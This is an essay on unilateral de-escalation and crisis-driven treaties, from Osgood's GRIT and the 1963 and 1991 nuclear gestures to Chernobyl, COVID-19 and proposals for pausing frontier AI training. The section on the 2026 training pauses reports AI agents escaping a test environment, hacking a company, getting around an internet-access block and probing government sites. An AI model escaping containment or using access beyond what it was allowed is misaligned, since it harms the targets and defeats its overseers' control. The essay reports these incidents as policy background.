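The psychologist Charles Osgood set out the method in *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962) and called it "graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension-reduction", or GRIT. Osgood thought that each superpower took the other's offers for tricks, so talks did little to reduce mistrust. Actions would be harder to dismiss if the government taking them followed certain rules:

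1. Announce each step in advance, as part of a policy of reducing tension.
2. Carry it out on schedule, whether or not the rival has promised anything.
3. Invite the rival to respond, but let it choose how.
4. Choose steps that the rival can easily check.
5. Keep enough strength to retaliate against an attack.
6. Continue for a while even if the rival does nothing.
7. Take larger steps if the rival responds in kind, and resist in proportion if it takes advantage.

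Unlike in ordinary bargaining, a government using the scheme acts without waiting for a promise. This is not unilateral disarmament, because the government keeps the power to retaliate and, if betrayed, loses only what it gave up in its latest step. According to Bidgood, a nonproliferation researcher who favours reviving the method, a longer list Osgood published in 1980 put much more weight on protecting the first mover.

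Bidgood also cites the scholar Nicholas Wheeler's objection that nothing in the scheme ensures that a rival who behaves well when little is at stake will do so later, when cheating would bring more. If each step is twice as large as the last, for example, every step is larger than all the earlier ones combined. A rival could therefore match several steps and still gain overall by cheating on the next.

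### Laboratory tests

Psychologists tested the scheme with the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by competing, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both compete. Svenn Lindskold of Ohio University ran many of the experiments in the 1970s and 1980s. Typically, participants believed they were playing another person but faced a programmed opponent, which announced cooperative moves and then made them. Lindskold found support for most of Osgood's rules. Announcing a cooperative move made participants more cooperative, and repeated conciliatory moves increased their trust.

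Later experimenters tested whether the scheme would work better if the opponent also copied each player's last move, a strategy known as tit for tat. They had 120 people play a version with six levels of cooperation and found that adding tit for tat brought no advantage.

The evidence on retaliation is less clear. In another experiment, the opponent first answered participants' attacks with penalties of various sizes, then switched to honest promises of cooperation. Participants who had received a penalty equal to their attack were more cooperative at first than those who had received a larger or smaller one. The difference soon faded, probably because the opponent never punished anyone who exploited its promises. An opponent that had not retaliated did about as well as one that had retaliated equally.

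These experiments show that strangers playing for points tend to respond to honest gestures. They are weak evidence about governments, which also have to satisfy generals, allies and voters. The laboratory opponent also always kept its word, whereas a government has to work out whether its rival is doing so.

### The Kennedy exchange

The sociologist Amitai Etzioni called a series of 1963 gestures "the Kennedy experiment". In a speech at American University in Washington on 10 June, President Kennedy urged Americans to re-examine their attitude to the Soviet Union and promised that the United States would not be the first to resume nuclear tests in the atmosphere.

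Soviet newspapers printed the speech in full, and the authorities did not jam American radio broadcasts of it. The next day, Moscow dropped its objection to sending United Nations observers to Yemen. Washington then stopped opposing full status for Hungary's delegation at the UN. On 15 June, Khrushchev welcomed the speech and announced a halt to the production of strategic bombers. The two governments signed the hotline agreement on 20 June and, with Britain, the Limited Test Ban Treaty on 5 August. In October, Kennedy approved wheat sales to the Soviet Union, and both governments backed a UN resolution against placing nuclear weapons in orbit. The exchange was already slowing before Kennedy's assassination in November.

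Bidgood treats this as GRIT in practice and notes that Kennedy's papers list Osgood's book. But according to those papers, a man in Michigan sent in one of the copies, which doesn't show that Kennedy read it.

The early steps also required little sacrifice from either side. The United States had completed a large series of atmospheric tests in 1962, and the Soviet Union was already relying more on missiles than on bombers. Both leaders had wanted calmer relations since the Cuban Missile Crisis. The exchange probably did more to reveal that desire than to create it, but it did so within days, when years of talks about inspections had not.

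### The initiatives of 1991

In August 1991 a failed coup in Moscow raised fears about who controlled the Soviet Union's nuclear weapons. President Bush asked advisers for proposals in early September and announced the resulting pledges on 27 September. Gorbachev replied with his own on 5 October. Most of the pledges concerned tactical weapons, which are short-range weapons for use on or near a battlefield.

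| Weapons | Bush, 27 September | Gorbachev, 5 October |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear artillery shells and short-range missile warheads | destroy all | destroy all, along with nuclear mines |
| Tactical weapons on ships and attack submarines | remove all, destroy many | remove all, destroy some |
| Air-defence warheads | – | withdraw, destroy some |
| Long-range bombers | take off alert | take off alert |
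| Long-range missiles | take 450 off alert, cancel mobile missile projects | take 503 off alert, keep rail-based missiles at their bases |
| Nuclear tests | – | stop for one year |

The two sides' steps did not match exactly. Gorbachev also proposed that both sides store the tactical weapons carried by aircraft, but the United States kept its nuclear bombs in Europe. Boris Yeltsin, Russia's president, confirmed and extended the Soviet pledges in January 1992. By that summer, the United States had finished the withdrawals it had promised, and Moscow had moved the tactical warheads from the other former Soviet republics to Russia.

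The initiatives took about a month from Bush's request to Gorbachev's reply, compared with nine years of talks for START. They also survived the Soviet collapse, partly because no parliament had to ratify them.

They were also easier than START because of the timing. After German reunification and the end of the Warsaw Pact, NATO had little use for artillery shells that would explode in Germany or Poland. Both governments also wanted to keep Soviet warheads out of the wrong hands, so what Washington asked Moscow to do already suited Moscow.

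In 2004 Stephen Rademaker, an American assistant secretary of state, said that Russia had not entirely kept its pledges. The Russian foreign ministry answered that the pledges were gestures of goodwill, not obligations. Nobody could settle the dispute, because the two sides had never exchanged lists of warheads or agreed on inspections.

Both countries have since moved away from the policy of 1991. In 2023 President Putin announced that Russia had sent tactical nuclear warheads to Belarus, from which Moscow had withdrawn such weapons in 1992. The same year, the US Congress ordered the development of a new nuclear cruise missile for submarines. Even so, the main withdrawals lasted about thirty years, longer than many treaties.

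### An offer the United States refused

Gorbachev had made an earlier offer that followed Osgood's rules closely. In July 1985 the Soviet Union announced that it would stop all nuclear tests from 6 August and invited the United States to do the same. It extended the moratorium several times, but the United States carried out more than twenty tests in the meantime, and the Soviet Union resumed testing in February 1987.

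American officials argued that the Soviet Union had just completed a series of tests and that nobody could reliably verify a halt. But the Reagan administration also wanted to keep testing for US weapons programmes, so better verification alone would probably not have changed its mind.

The moratorium improved the prospects for verification. In 1986 Soviet scientists allowed American seismologists, organised by a private environmental group, to install instruments near the main Soviet test site. While the two governments were still arguing about monitoring inside the country, the seismologists showed that it was possible.

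| First step | Reply | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Kennedy's pledge on atmospheric tests, June 1963 | halt to Soviet bomber production | 5 days |
| Soviet test moratorium, August 1985 | none | – |
| Bush's nuclear initiative, September 1991 | Gorbachev's initiative | 8 days |
| Soviet test moratorium, October 1991 | US test moratorium, imposed by Congress | about 1 year |

Whether a rival matched a unilateral step depended more on what it wanted to keep than on how easily compliance could be checked. The United States declined to join the Soviet nuclear test moratorium in 1985, even though seismographs could largely monitor it, but in 1991 it accepted Soviet promises about warheads it had no means of counting. Matching unilateral steps saves negotiating time, but it can still mean waiting for a government that wants to stop.

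That is discouraging for AI, because the United States and China both value training more powerful models far more than the United States and the Soviet Union valued their artillery shells in 1991. The 1985 offer is therefore the closer precedent for a training pause.

### Declarations about military AI

Governments give up less when they make declarations about using AI in war. In a 2023 paper for RSIS, Simon Cleobury proposed that the five permanent members of the UN Security Council each promise never to use AI in the command and control of their nuclear weapons. The Council could then endorse the promises and call on all states to keep humans responsible for decisions to use force. Cleobury thought this could happen fairly quickly, but admitted that moratoria and declarations are hard to verify and easy to revoke.

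The 2024 US–Chinese understanding on nuclear weapons already covers part of this. Such a promise is quick to make because it changes little that outsiders can see. They can't tell whether an officer weighed a machine's recommendation or simply approved it.

### The training pauses of 2026

Companies have come closest to a unilateral halt in advanced AI. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. On 18 August, OpenAI disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) on its newest models for two weeks. Its largest planned training run remained on hold, but smaller ones continued.

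OpenAI paused again in September, after an agent in training got around a block on internet access. According to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), the pause covered all training, testing and use of tools by its most capable models. Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) reports that it ended on 1 October, after 11 days.

Anthropic, OpenAI's main American rival, also paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks, according to *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026). But Anthropic was responding to incidents involving its own models, and did not present the pause as an answer to OpenAI's. There is no public sign that Google DeepMind, Meta or any Chinese developer stopped work in response to either company.

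Governments did not follow either. On 8 September, US treasury secretary Scott Bessent said a pause was impossible "because the Chinese won't pause", according to the Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026). After OpenAI's second pause, President Trump told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" (Condon, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, 2026).

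This should not count as a failure of Osgood's method, because the companies were not using it. They stopped to repair their security, told the public afterwards or partway through, and did not ask anyone to match them. OpenAI's condition for restarting in September was that its own safeguards worked, whatever its rivals did.

### Could a rival have seen them?

A rival would have had to rely almost entirely on what the companies chose to disclose. On 19 August, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) described OpenAI and Anthropic as diverging, because Anthropic had just said that its most capable models would not require a pause if it followed its planned safeguards. Anthropic had almost certainly paused its riskier training by then, but didn't reveal this for another twelve days.

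The end of the September pause was no easier to see. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October but did not announce it until 23 October, the date given in Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). A rival that stopped training on 25 September, when OpenAI disclosed the pause, and waited for news of a restart would have stayed paused for three weeks after OpenAI resumed.

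Customers would not have noticed the pause either, because ChatGPT and the service that other companies use to run OpenAI's models continued as normal, according to *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), a report in the Beijing business newspaper 北京商报. Chinese readers learned of the pause within days, but from OpenAI's own account. Satellite images might show an entire data centre shutting down, but they could not easily show a company moving its chips from training a new model to serving customers with an old one.

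### Calls for coordinated pacing

OpenAI and Anthropic have both said they want the whole industry to be able to slow down together. In June 2026, Anthropic became the first leading developer to call for a globally coordinated way to pause, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In late July, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to slow AI (The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*). Both companies endorsed the letter.

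The signatories argued that competition prevents any single company from slowing down alone. By September, OpenAI was also offering to work with other companies on voluntary standards, "with or without government support" (Lehane, 2026, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*). Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, wanted countries to develop compatible rules for when AI development should slow or stop. None of these statements committed a company to a particular step on a particular date. They call for negotiated coordination, which involves delays.

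*Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, who called the pauses a good first step but wanted pacing to be "predictable" and "verifiable". Osgood's rules require much the same. A company could announce a month ahead that it would not start any large training runs for two weeks, invite its competitors to join, let outside evaluators inspect its records, and report its restart the same day. OpenAI and Anthropic have already agreed to have METR review their incidents, so METR may be an evaluator they would both accept. A Chinese company would have less reason to trust an American evaluator.

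The first mover might give up little. In Gan's model, a leading country that stops alone has about a year before its rival overtakes it, and 11 days is only 3% of that. A short pause would also test Bessent's claim about China at little risk. The legal risk is a bigger concern, because American regulators can treat a public invitation to competitors to restrict output as an offer to collude. Anthropic's call for a "lawful" mechanism suggests the company is aware of this problem.

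### Steps governments could take

Governments do not face that legal problem, and Chinese state media have suggested that Beijing might want the United States to act first. According to the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, a post by the state broadcaster CCTV argued that the United States should prove its rules apply to its own companies before asking China to restrict models.

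The think tank replies that the United States has already done much of this. It temporarily forced Anthropic to withdraw two models and had OpenAI limit the release of another, while exempting downloadable Chinese models from its review system. But Washington has kept the system's rules secret and has not presented them as restraint that China might match. Osgood's first rule is to announce a step, and publishing the review rules would be a smaller concession than a pause.

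The Center for American Progress also suggests sharing research on how to keep AI under human control, even if China does not reciprocate. This would still be worthwhile because safer Chinese models would benefit Americans too. However, it would not slow AI development in either country.

Moving from small steps to a long pause would take time. Suppose two countries pause large training runs for one week, then double the length of each later pause, with four weeks between pauses to check on each other. They would complete pauses of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 weeks before starting one of 32 weeks, almost a year after they began. If they began in January 2027, the 32-week pause would start about six months before Kokotajlo's median date for the Automated Coder. Bush moved faster in 1991 by skipping the small steps and offering, in a single speech, most of what the United States was prepared to give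 up.

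## Agreements reached within months of a crisis

Bush made that offer about five weeks after the coup in Moscow failed. Crises have also led large groups of governments to accept binding agreements within months, and these cases are the main evidence that an AI treaty could come suddenly. In the best-known case, governments adopted two conventions exactly five months after a Soviet nuclear reactor exploded at Chernobyl on 26 April 1986.

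### Policy windows

The usual explanation for such bursts comes from the political scientist John Kingdon. For *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), he interviewed people who worked on health and transport policy to learn why the US government takes up some subjects and ignores others. He concluded that large changes happen when officials see something as a problem, specialists have a workable solution, and the political mood is favourable. When these coincide, a *policy window* opens, usually briefly.

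Specialists normally develop their proposals before a crisis, revising them for years with little prospect of success, and then attach them to whatever problem has just alarmed ministers. The opportunity to act may pass before anyone could design a new proposal. It can also end because officials feel they have dealt with the problem, or because the people who cared about it leave office.

A *focusing event* is a sudden, rare and harmful event that officials and the public learn about at the same time. Thomas Birkland, another political scientist, compared how the US Congress responded to earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. Disasters changed policy more when an organised group was ready to use them. For example, earthquake engineers had proposals for safer building, but there was no comparable lobby for hurricanes, which mostly led to debates about relief.

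A shock of this kind brings in heads of government, who can overrule their ministries. It also makes inaction seem more harmful and makes casting a veto embarrassing. Wilkinson and colleagues add that authority tends to concentrate in a few hands during an emergency, but that decisions still stall if others dispute that authority or if no institution can carry them out.

The effect lasts longer after some crises than others. After the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in March 1989, Congress took 17 months to pass an oil pollution law that had been deadlocked since the 1970s. The economist Anthony Downs argued in 1972 that public interest in a problem fades as people realise what solving it would cost. If so, the expensive parts of a reform are the most likely to remain unsettled when interest fades.

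Kingdon was describing one country, but a treaty requires a policy window in several countries at once. If two governments are each open to an agreement in one month out of ten, and their windows open independently, both will be open in only one month out of a hundred. A disaster that frightens both governments makes an overlap much more likely, which is a reason to expect treaties to cluster after shared shocks.

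### From the explosion to the conventions

Two days after the Chernobyl explosion, instruments at a Swedish nuclear plant detected unusual radiation, and Moscow acknowledged the accident that evening. On 21 May the IAEA's Board of Governors decided to convene experts to draft two agreements. According to the IAEA's *Measures to Strengthen International Co-operation in Nuclear Safety and Radiological Protection* (1986), experts from 62 countries met in Vienna on 21 July and approved both texts by consensus on 15 August. A special session of the agency's General Conference adopted them on 26 September.

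One convention requires a government to notify any country that a nuclear accident on its territory might affect. The other sets the terms on which countries request and provide emergency help.

The notification convention took effect on 27 October 1986 and the assistance convention the following February. The drafters made this possible by requiring the consent of only three states and by counting a signature as consent unless a government specified otherwise. Argentina's expert found the low number worrying. The low threshold also makes the conventions look faster than they were, because each bound only the governments that had joined, and the United States did not ratify them until 1988. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* page now lists 136 parties.

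Under consensus, any of the 62 delegations could have blocked the texts, but the record of the last meeting shows that several chose not to. Iran's expert had threatened to block them but backed down. India's called the drafts "flawed by congenital defects" but let them through. The American expert, who until the day before had instructions to oppose even an implicit reference to nuclear weapons, accepted a compromise and cited world public opinion. Italy reserved its position on the scope of the notification convention but did not stop the others. The veto was much weaker in practice than on the night in November 2026 when Russia held out against the word "negotiate" in the talks on autonomous weapons.

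### The guidelines of 1984 and 1985

The experts had earlier work to build on. OECD Nuclear Energy Agency and IAEA's *International Nuclear Law in the Post-Chernobyl Period* (2006) traces the idea to the mid-1960s, when the IAEA worked on an emergency assistance treaty but gave up. Interest revived after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. In 1982 the Netherlands, Sweden and the United States proposed that government representatives prepare a convention. The Board instead asked experts to study the options. The prevailing view was that a treaty would take too long, so the agency should first produce voluntary guidelines that might later serve as the basis for one.

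The IAEA then published two sets of guidelines. *Guidelines for Mutual Emergency Assistance Arrangements in Connection with a Nuclear Accident* (1984) offered model terms that countries could adopt in advance or during an emergency. *Guidelines on Reportable Events, Integrated Planning and Information Exchange* (1985) covered what neighbouring countries should tell each other. The drafters reused much of both in the conventions.

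| Subject | Voluntary guidelines | Conventions |
|---|---|---|
| When to notify | a release may cross a border and "could be of radiological safety significance" | the same test, in nearly the same words |
| What to report | seven kinds of information, from the facility's identity to the weather | all seven, plus the assumed cause and the expected course of the release |
| Contact points | reachable 24 hours a day | available continuously |
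| Control of foreign helpers | host country has overall control; the team's own leader directs it | the same |
| Confidentiality | protect all information exchanged | use information freely unless the sender gives it in confidence |
| Joint emergency plans and exercises | a full chapter | left to separate agreements |

The biggest change was from "should" to "shall". Sweden's expert pointed out that no multilateral agreement had previously contained binding obligations of this type.

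This case supports people who favour small steps. The sequence they recommend, voluntary measures first and binding ones later, worked within three years of the first guidelines. Expert contacts also continued while relations between the superpowers were very bad. Soviet and American experts both took part in the group that met in May 1984 to write the second set of guidelines, while the Soviet Union was boycotting the nuclear arms talks.

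But the guidelines probably saved less time than the dates suggest. The group that wrote the first set met for only five days, in April 1983. Approvals and gaps between meetings took up most of the two years between the Board's request and publication. Experts in the summer of 1986 could perhaps have written similar terms in a few extra weeks. But they could not have established as quickly that both blocs found the terms acceptable, or created an agency that both blocs belonged to.

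The five months also cover only the last stage of the process. Counting from the proposal of February 1982, the conventions took four years and seven months. That is only slightly faster than the Cold War arms treaties, although the conventions required no inspectors and no arms cuts.

### What the conventions left out

The main political dispute in Vienna was over which accidents the notification convention should cover. Many delegations wanted governments to report every dangerous release, including those from nuclear weapons and weapons tests. The final text requires notification of accidents involving reactors, including military ones, fuel facilities and waste, but not weapons. An article added at the end allows governments to report other accidents if they wish. China, Britain, the Soviet Union and the United States indicated that they would do so.

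The trigger for notification is also vague because nobody defined "radiological safety significance". The Swiss expert warned that countries would interpret the term differently, as European governments had after Chernobyl. The drafters did not adopt Switzerland's simpler proposal, that a government taking measures to protect its own population from radiation must tell its neighbours. The country where the accident happens therefore decides whether it is serious enough to report, the weakness Chernobyl had exposed.

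Argentina's expert complained that the drafters had ignored the 1985 guidelines' chapters on reportable events and on joint planning. Iran had tried to add a mention of emergency planning, and the United States had opposed it. Austria regretted that the conventions did not cover responsibility for damage, and wanted early work on compensating victims in other countries.

The largest omission was reactor safety. Neither convention would have made the Chernobyl reactor less likely to explode. At the special session, the IAEA circulated a resolution text that called for governments to examine binding safety standards for nuclear plants and described compliance checks by the agency's own staff as desirable. Governments did not adopt a Convention on Nuclear Safety until 1994, eight years after the accident. It covers only civil power plants on land and relies on governments reviewing one another's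 reports rather than on inspectors. Cameron (2009) observes in *Nuclear Safety After Chernobyl* that the two 1986 conventions show how determined governments were to keep control of nuclear matters at home.

Chernobyl therefore led quickly to rules on warning and assistance, but rules on how governments ran their reactors came slowly and were weak. Even the warning and assistance rules needed further work, and the IAEA did not publish the first manual on how to apply them until January 1989, more than two years after the notification convention took effect.

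### The hotline

During the Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962, Khrushchev's long letter offering a settlement took about twelve hours to reach Washington in full. By the end, both leaders were broadcasting messages over the radio to save time. The United States proposed a direct communications link that December at the disarmament conference in Geneva. The Soviet Union accepted on 5 April 1963, the two governments signed a memorandum on 20 June, and the line opened on 30 August.

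Nearly eight months passed between the end of the crisis and the signing. The United States took more than a month to make its proposal, and Moscow took almost four months to accept it in principle. The negotiation then took eleven weeks, and the installation took another ten.

Writers on nuclear strategy had suggested a direct line before the crisis, and American disarmament proposals from early 1962 included better communication to prevent accidental war. The line used ordinary technology, with teleprinters at each end, a cable route through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, and a radio link as backup. The permanent connection between the two governments was new. The agreement took effect on signature, without a Senate vote, and did not require either side to give up any weapons.

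The test ban came six weeks after the hotline agreement and did restrict what the two sides could do, but they had been negotiating it since 1958.

### Resolution 1373

The fastest of these responses came after the attacks of 11 September 2001. On 28 September, 17 days later, the UN Security Council unanimously adopted resolution 1373, which the United States had drafted. It required every UN member to make financing terrorism a crime, freeze terrorists' assets, deny them refuge and report on progress within 90 days. It also set up a committee of the Council's members to monitor compliance.

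Much of Resolution 1373 came from a 1999 convention against the financing of terrorism, which needed 22 ratifications to take effect and had four on the day of the September 11 attacks. The UN Security Council used its power under the Charter to bind all 189 members at once, without waiting for parliaments to approve the obligations, although many countries still had to change their laws. Earlier Council sanctions had targeted particular countries or groups. The resolution was new in imposing general rules with no end date, much as a legislature would.

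The Council managed this partly by leaving out a definition of terrorism, which governments had never agreed on. Separate UN negotiations on a comprehensive terrorism convention began in 2000 and were still stuck on the definition more than two decades later.

Resolution 1373 tried to limit the capabilities of terrorist groups, not those of the governments that voted for it. It is therefore a poor precedent for great powers restraining themselves, especially as China and the United States both have vetoes. It is more relevant to what might happen after those two countries reach a deal, because the Security Council could then extend parts of the deal to all other countries within weeks. Countries without a seat on the Council would have good reason to object, since they would have had no say in the rules.

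### The Financial Stability Board

The investment bank Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy on 15 September 2008, and credit markets around the world froze. Six and a half months later, on 2 April 2009, the leaders of the G20 group of large economies announced a Financial Stability Board to monitor risks to the financial system and coordinate regulators.

The Financial Stability Board was the Financial Stability Forum with a new name, more members and a stronger mandate. The G7 countries had set up the forum in 1999, after the Asian financial crisis, to bring together finance ministries, central banks and regulators, and it already had a secretariat in Basel. The new board admitted the rest of the G20, including China, India and Brazil, and its members agreed to peer reviews. Its charter creates no legal obligations.

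Wilkinson and colleagues use the financial crisis as their main example of success. They attribute the quick response to existing institutions, harm that hit all the major economies at once, and a cause that experts understood. They also note that poorer countries had little influence over rules that affected them.

The rules that restricted banks took longer. Regulators on the Basel Committee, which dates from 1974, agreed the main part of a new standard called Basel III in December 2010, 27 months after Lehman failed. It required banks to hold more of the safest capital, raising the minimum from 2% of risk-weighted assets to 4.5%, with a further buffer of 2.5%. Banks had until 2019 to comply fully. The crisis led to a reorganised committee in under seven months, but a fully effective limit took just over ten years, even though the governments involved were mostly on good terms and the regulators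 had negotiated two earlier versions of the standard.

### What a crisis speeds up

| Agreement | Time from crisis | What already existed | What was new | Limits on the governments' own capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotline | 8 months | the proposal, the Geneva forum, telegraph technology | permanent direct link | none |
| Chernobyl conventions | 5 months | guidelines, the IAEA | duty to notify, legal terms for assistance | none |
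| Resolution 1373 | 17 days | 1999 convention, the Council's powers | general rules binding on all UN members | none; aimed at terrorist groups |
| Financial Stability Board | 6.5 months | predecessor body, secretariat | wider membership and mandate | none; bank capital limits came later |

These four cases are among the fastest, so they show what a crisis can produce at best. Many other crises have led to nothing. In these four, governments improved communication, took on duties to help, regulated someone else or enlarged an existing organisation, but even here none quickly accepted a limit on something it valued.

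States have sometimes limited their weapons soon after a crisis. Bush and Gorbachev withdrew thousands of warheads after the 1991 Soviet coup attempt, and Syria agreed to surrender its chemical weapons within a month of a sarin attack in 2013. But the superpowers were giving up weapons they no longer wanted, and Syria was a weak state under threat of American bombing. Neither condition applies to the leading AI programmes.

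Judging by these cases, a serious AI accident could plausibly lead within a year to a duty to report dangerous incidents, agreed terms for helping to contain an escaped system, and a stronger mandate for some existing body. The United States and China already agreed on an incident channel in September 2026, so part of that quick gain has already been made. A verified cap on training would take years, as reactor safety standards and bank capital rules did even after disasters had shown they were needed.

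A duty to report AI incidents would also be harder to enforce than the one governments adopted in 1986. Any country that radioactive fallout reaches can measure it, so a government that hides an accident is likely to be caught, as Moscow was within two days when Swedish instruments detected the fallout. A country attacked by an escaped AI system might see the damage without being able to tell whose system it was. And if an AI broke out of a laboratory's controls but did no harm abroad, other governments would have nothing to detect, although this is the kind of incident they would most want to be warned about.

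## Crises that produced no agreement or a late one

The agreements after Chernobyl and the attacks of 2001 show that governments can adopt binding rules within months of a crisis. They don't show how often this happens, because a list of treaties leaves out the crises that produced none. For example, if 16 of the 20 treaties on a list each followed a different crisis, but the same period had 160 crises of similar size, then only one crisis in ten led to a treaty.

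Wilkinson and colleagues write that international regimes have "rarely emerged from foresight alone". This describes how treaties originate, but a government deciding how far to rely on a future AI crisis needs to know how likely a crisis is to lead to a treaty.

Nobody has a complete count of how often crises lead to international agreements, but there are small counts for nuclear power and public health. Of the three best-known accidents at nuclear power plants, only Chernobyl led to a treaty within a few years. Between 2009 and 2024, eleven international outbreaks tested the International Health Regulations, the binding rules on the spread of disease. Only COVID-19 led governments to rewrite the regulations substantially or negotiate a new treaty. Most of the other outbreaks were far milder, so a large AI disaster might have a better than one-in-eleven chance of leading to an agreement.

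### Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Little radioactivity escaped, but about 140,000 people left their homes. The Option Space, a newsletter on AI and geopolitics, includes the accident in a study of *warning shots*, events that make an extreme future risk vivid without being global catastrophes themselves.

The reforms that followed the 1979 Three Mile Island accident were mostly American. The US regulator changed its rules on operator training and emergency planning. That December, the industry set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which inspected plants and compared their performance. Other governments studied the American reports, and some sent observers, but no treaty followed. According to The Option Space, the accident had exposed failures that the United States could fix alone.

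The IAEA responded with voluntary safety reviews. *New directions in nuclear safety* (1986), by Rosen, the head of the agency's safety division, describes teams of 10 to 15 specialists who spent two or three weeks at a plant and suggested improvements. The teams came only if the host country invited them, and they did not check whether the plant complied with any rules. By the time of the Chernobyl accident, they had made nine visits, none to an American or Soviet plant. Five years later, they had reviewed only 15% of the world's operating power reactors, according to *Nuclear Power Safety* (1991), a report by the GAO, the US Congress's audit office.

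In 1982, 44 of the 56 countries that answered an IAEA questionnaire said they might need outside help after a major radiation accident. American officials wanted an agreement settling in advance who would pay for such help and who would be liable if it went wrong. But GAO's *International Response To Nuclear Power Reactor Safety Concerns* (1985) found that most countries were unwilling to commit even to developing one.

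The audit office published that finding on 30 September 1985. Less than a year later, governments adopted a convention on that subject. The IAEA, its experts and its draft terms had hardly changed in between, so the explosion at Chernobyl is the obvious explanation. This comparison is better evidence that a crisis can produce agreement than the speed of the 1986 negotiations alone.

### Fukushima

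In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami caused meltdowns in three reactors at Fukushima, Japan. The accident received the highest rating on the international scale, the same as Chernobyl, but governments adopted only a non-binding action plan.

Switzerland later proposed amending the Convention on Nuclear Safety to require governments to design new plants and upgrade old ones to prevent long-term contamination of the surrounding area. The United States and Russia opposed the change. In February 2015 the convention's members settled for a declaration with similar aims but no legal force.

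The response was weaker partly because the wind carried most of the fallout over the Pacific, and partly because the 1986 conventions already covered warning and assistance, leaving only the expensive reforms.

### WannaCry

In May 2017 a program called WannaCry spread to more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day, locking their files and demanding payment. It affected about a third of the hospital trusts in England's National Health Service. An independent researcher stopped the spread that evening by buying an internet domain name.

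Britain responded to WannaCry by centralising its handling of cyber emergencies. The attack had little effect on international law, which Wilkinson and colleagues attribute to the lack of any institution with jurisdiction or prepared procedures. They also credit it with clarifying that states should not attack hospitals and other essential services. This seems generous, because the UN norms they cite are voluntary and date from 2015, two years before the attack. In June 2017, a month after the attack, a UN expert group working on such rules ended its work without agreeing on a report.

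Powerful governments also had something to lose. WannaCry spread using a leaked hacking tool that the US National Security Agency had built. A treaty strict enough to prevent a repeat might have restricted the intelligence agencies of the countries negotiating it.

### COVID-19

The World Health Organization (WHO) declared COVID-19 an international emergency on 30 January 2020. Governments did not agree to negotiate a treaty until December 2021. They adopted the Pandemic Agreement by consensus on 20 May 2025, after more than three years of talks, according to WHO's *Seventy-eighth World Health Assembly* (2025).

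As of December 2026, no country has signed or ratified the agreement. The negotiators had postponed an annex on how countries share samples and genetic data from dangerous pathogens, and what they receive in return, and the agreement opens for signature only after governments adopt it (CIDRAP's *World Health Assembly adopts Pandemic Agreement, ups funding for WHO*). Governments missed their first deadline for the annex, in May 2026, and in November they reaffirmed a target of May 2027 (WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026)). If they meet it, signing will begin more than seven years after the emergency was declared, and the agreement will still need sixty ratifications to take effect.

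Poorer countries do not want to share samples of a new virus and then be the last to get the vaccine. Cullinan (2026), in *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*, describes the African governments' proposal, under which samples and data would stay with countries or regions and manufacturers would have to sign a benefit-sharing contract with WHO before using them. The European Union has proposed a rival system. According to Buder (2026), in *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement*, both proposals include binding contracts, but they differ on where to keep the material and when a company's obligation to share benefits begins.

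Revising the existing rules was faster. Governments amended the International Health Regulations in June 2024, and the changes took effect in September 2025. Such amendments bind every member that does not reject them by a deadline, so they did not have to wait for dozens of ratifications. Eleven countries rejected them, some only until their parliaments could approve them. One was the United States, which had started the revision with its own proposals in January 2022 but had a different president by the time it rejected the amendments in July 2025. HHS's *The United States Rejects Amendments to International Health Regulations* (2025) claimed that the changes would let WHO order lockdowns, although WHO's recommendations under the regulations are not binding.

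### Two lists of conditions

Wilkinson and colleagues list four conditions for success: shared harm, existing institutions and a well-understood cause (all present in the 2008 financial crisis), plus authority concentrated in a few hands. The Option Space lists five: existing institutions, a clear cause, harm across borders, political alignment and available solutions. The table shows how the four disappointing cases score on both lists, with Chernobyl and the financial crisis for comparison. Several of the scores are debatable.

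| Condition | On which list | Three Mile Island | Fukushima | WannaCry | COVID-19 | Chernobyl | 2008 crisis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing institution | both | yes | yes | no | yes, but weak | yes | yes |
| Agreement on the cause | both | yes | yes | after months | no | yes | yes |
| Harm across borders | list of five | no | little | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Similar harm to all major powers | list of four | no | no | partly | mostly | no | mostly |
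| Concentrated authority | list of four | only at home | only at home | only at home | only at home | no | yes |
| Political alignment | list of five | no | no | no | no | yes | yes |
| Available solution | list of five | partly | yes | partly | partly | yes | yes |
| International result | – | voluntary reviews | non-binding plan | very little | treaty text after 5 years, still unsigned | two conventions in 5 months | new board in 6.5 months, without legal force |

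Only political alignment separates the two quick responses from the other four. But the best evidence that governments were aligned is that they agreed, so alignment explains little and is hard to use for prediction. In September 1985, for example, an observer would have rated governments as unaligned on nuclear assistance.

The table gives little support to the idea that a crisis must harm states symmetrically to produce an agreement. Chernobyl's fallout landed mainly on the Soviet Union and the rest of Europe, yet the conventions came quickly. COVID-19 killed people in every major power, and the agreement came late. Fukushima suggests that an institution, a known cause and a workable proposal are not enough to produce an agreement when the proposal is expensive.

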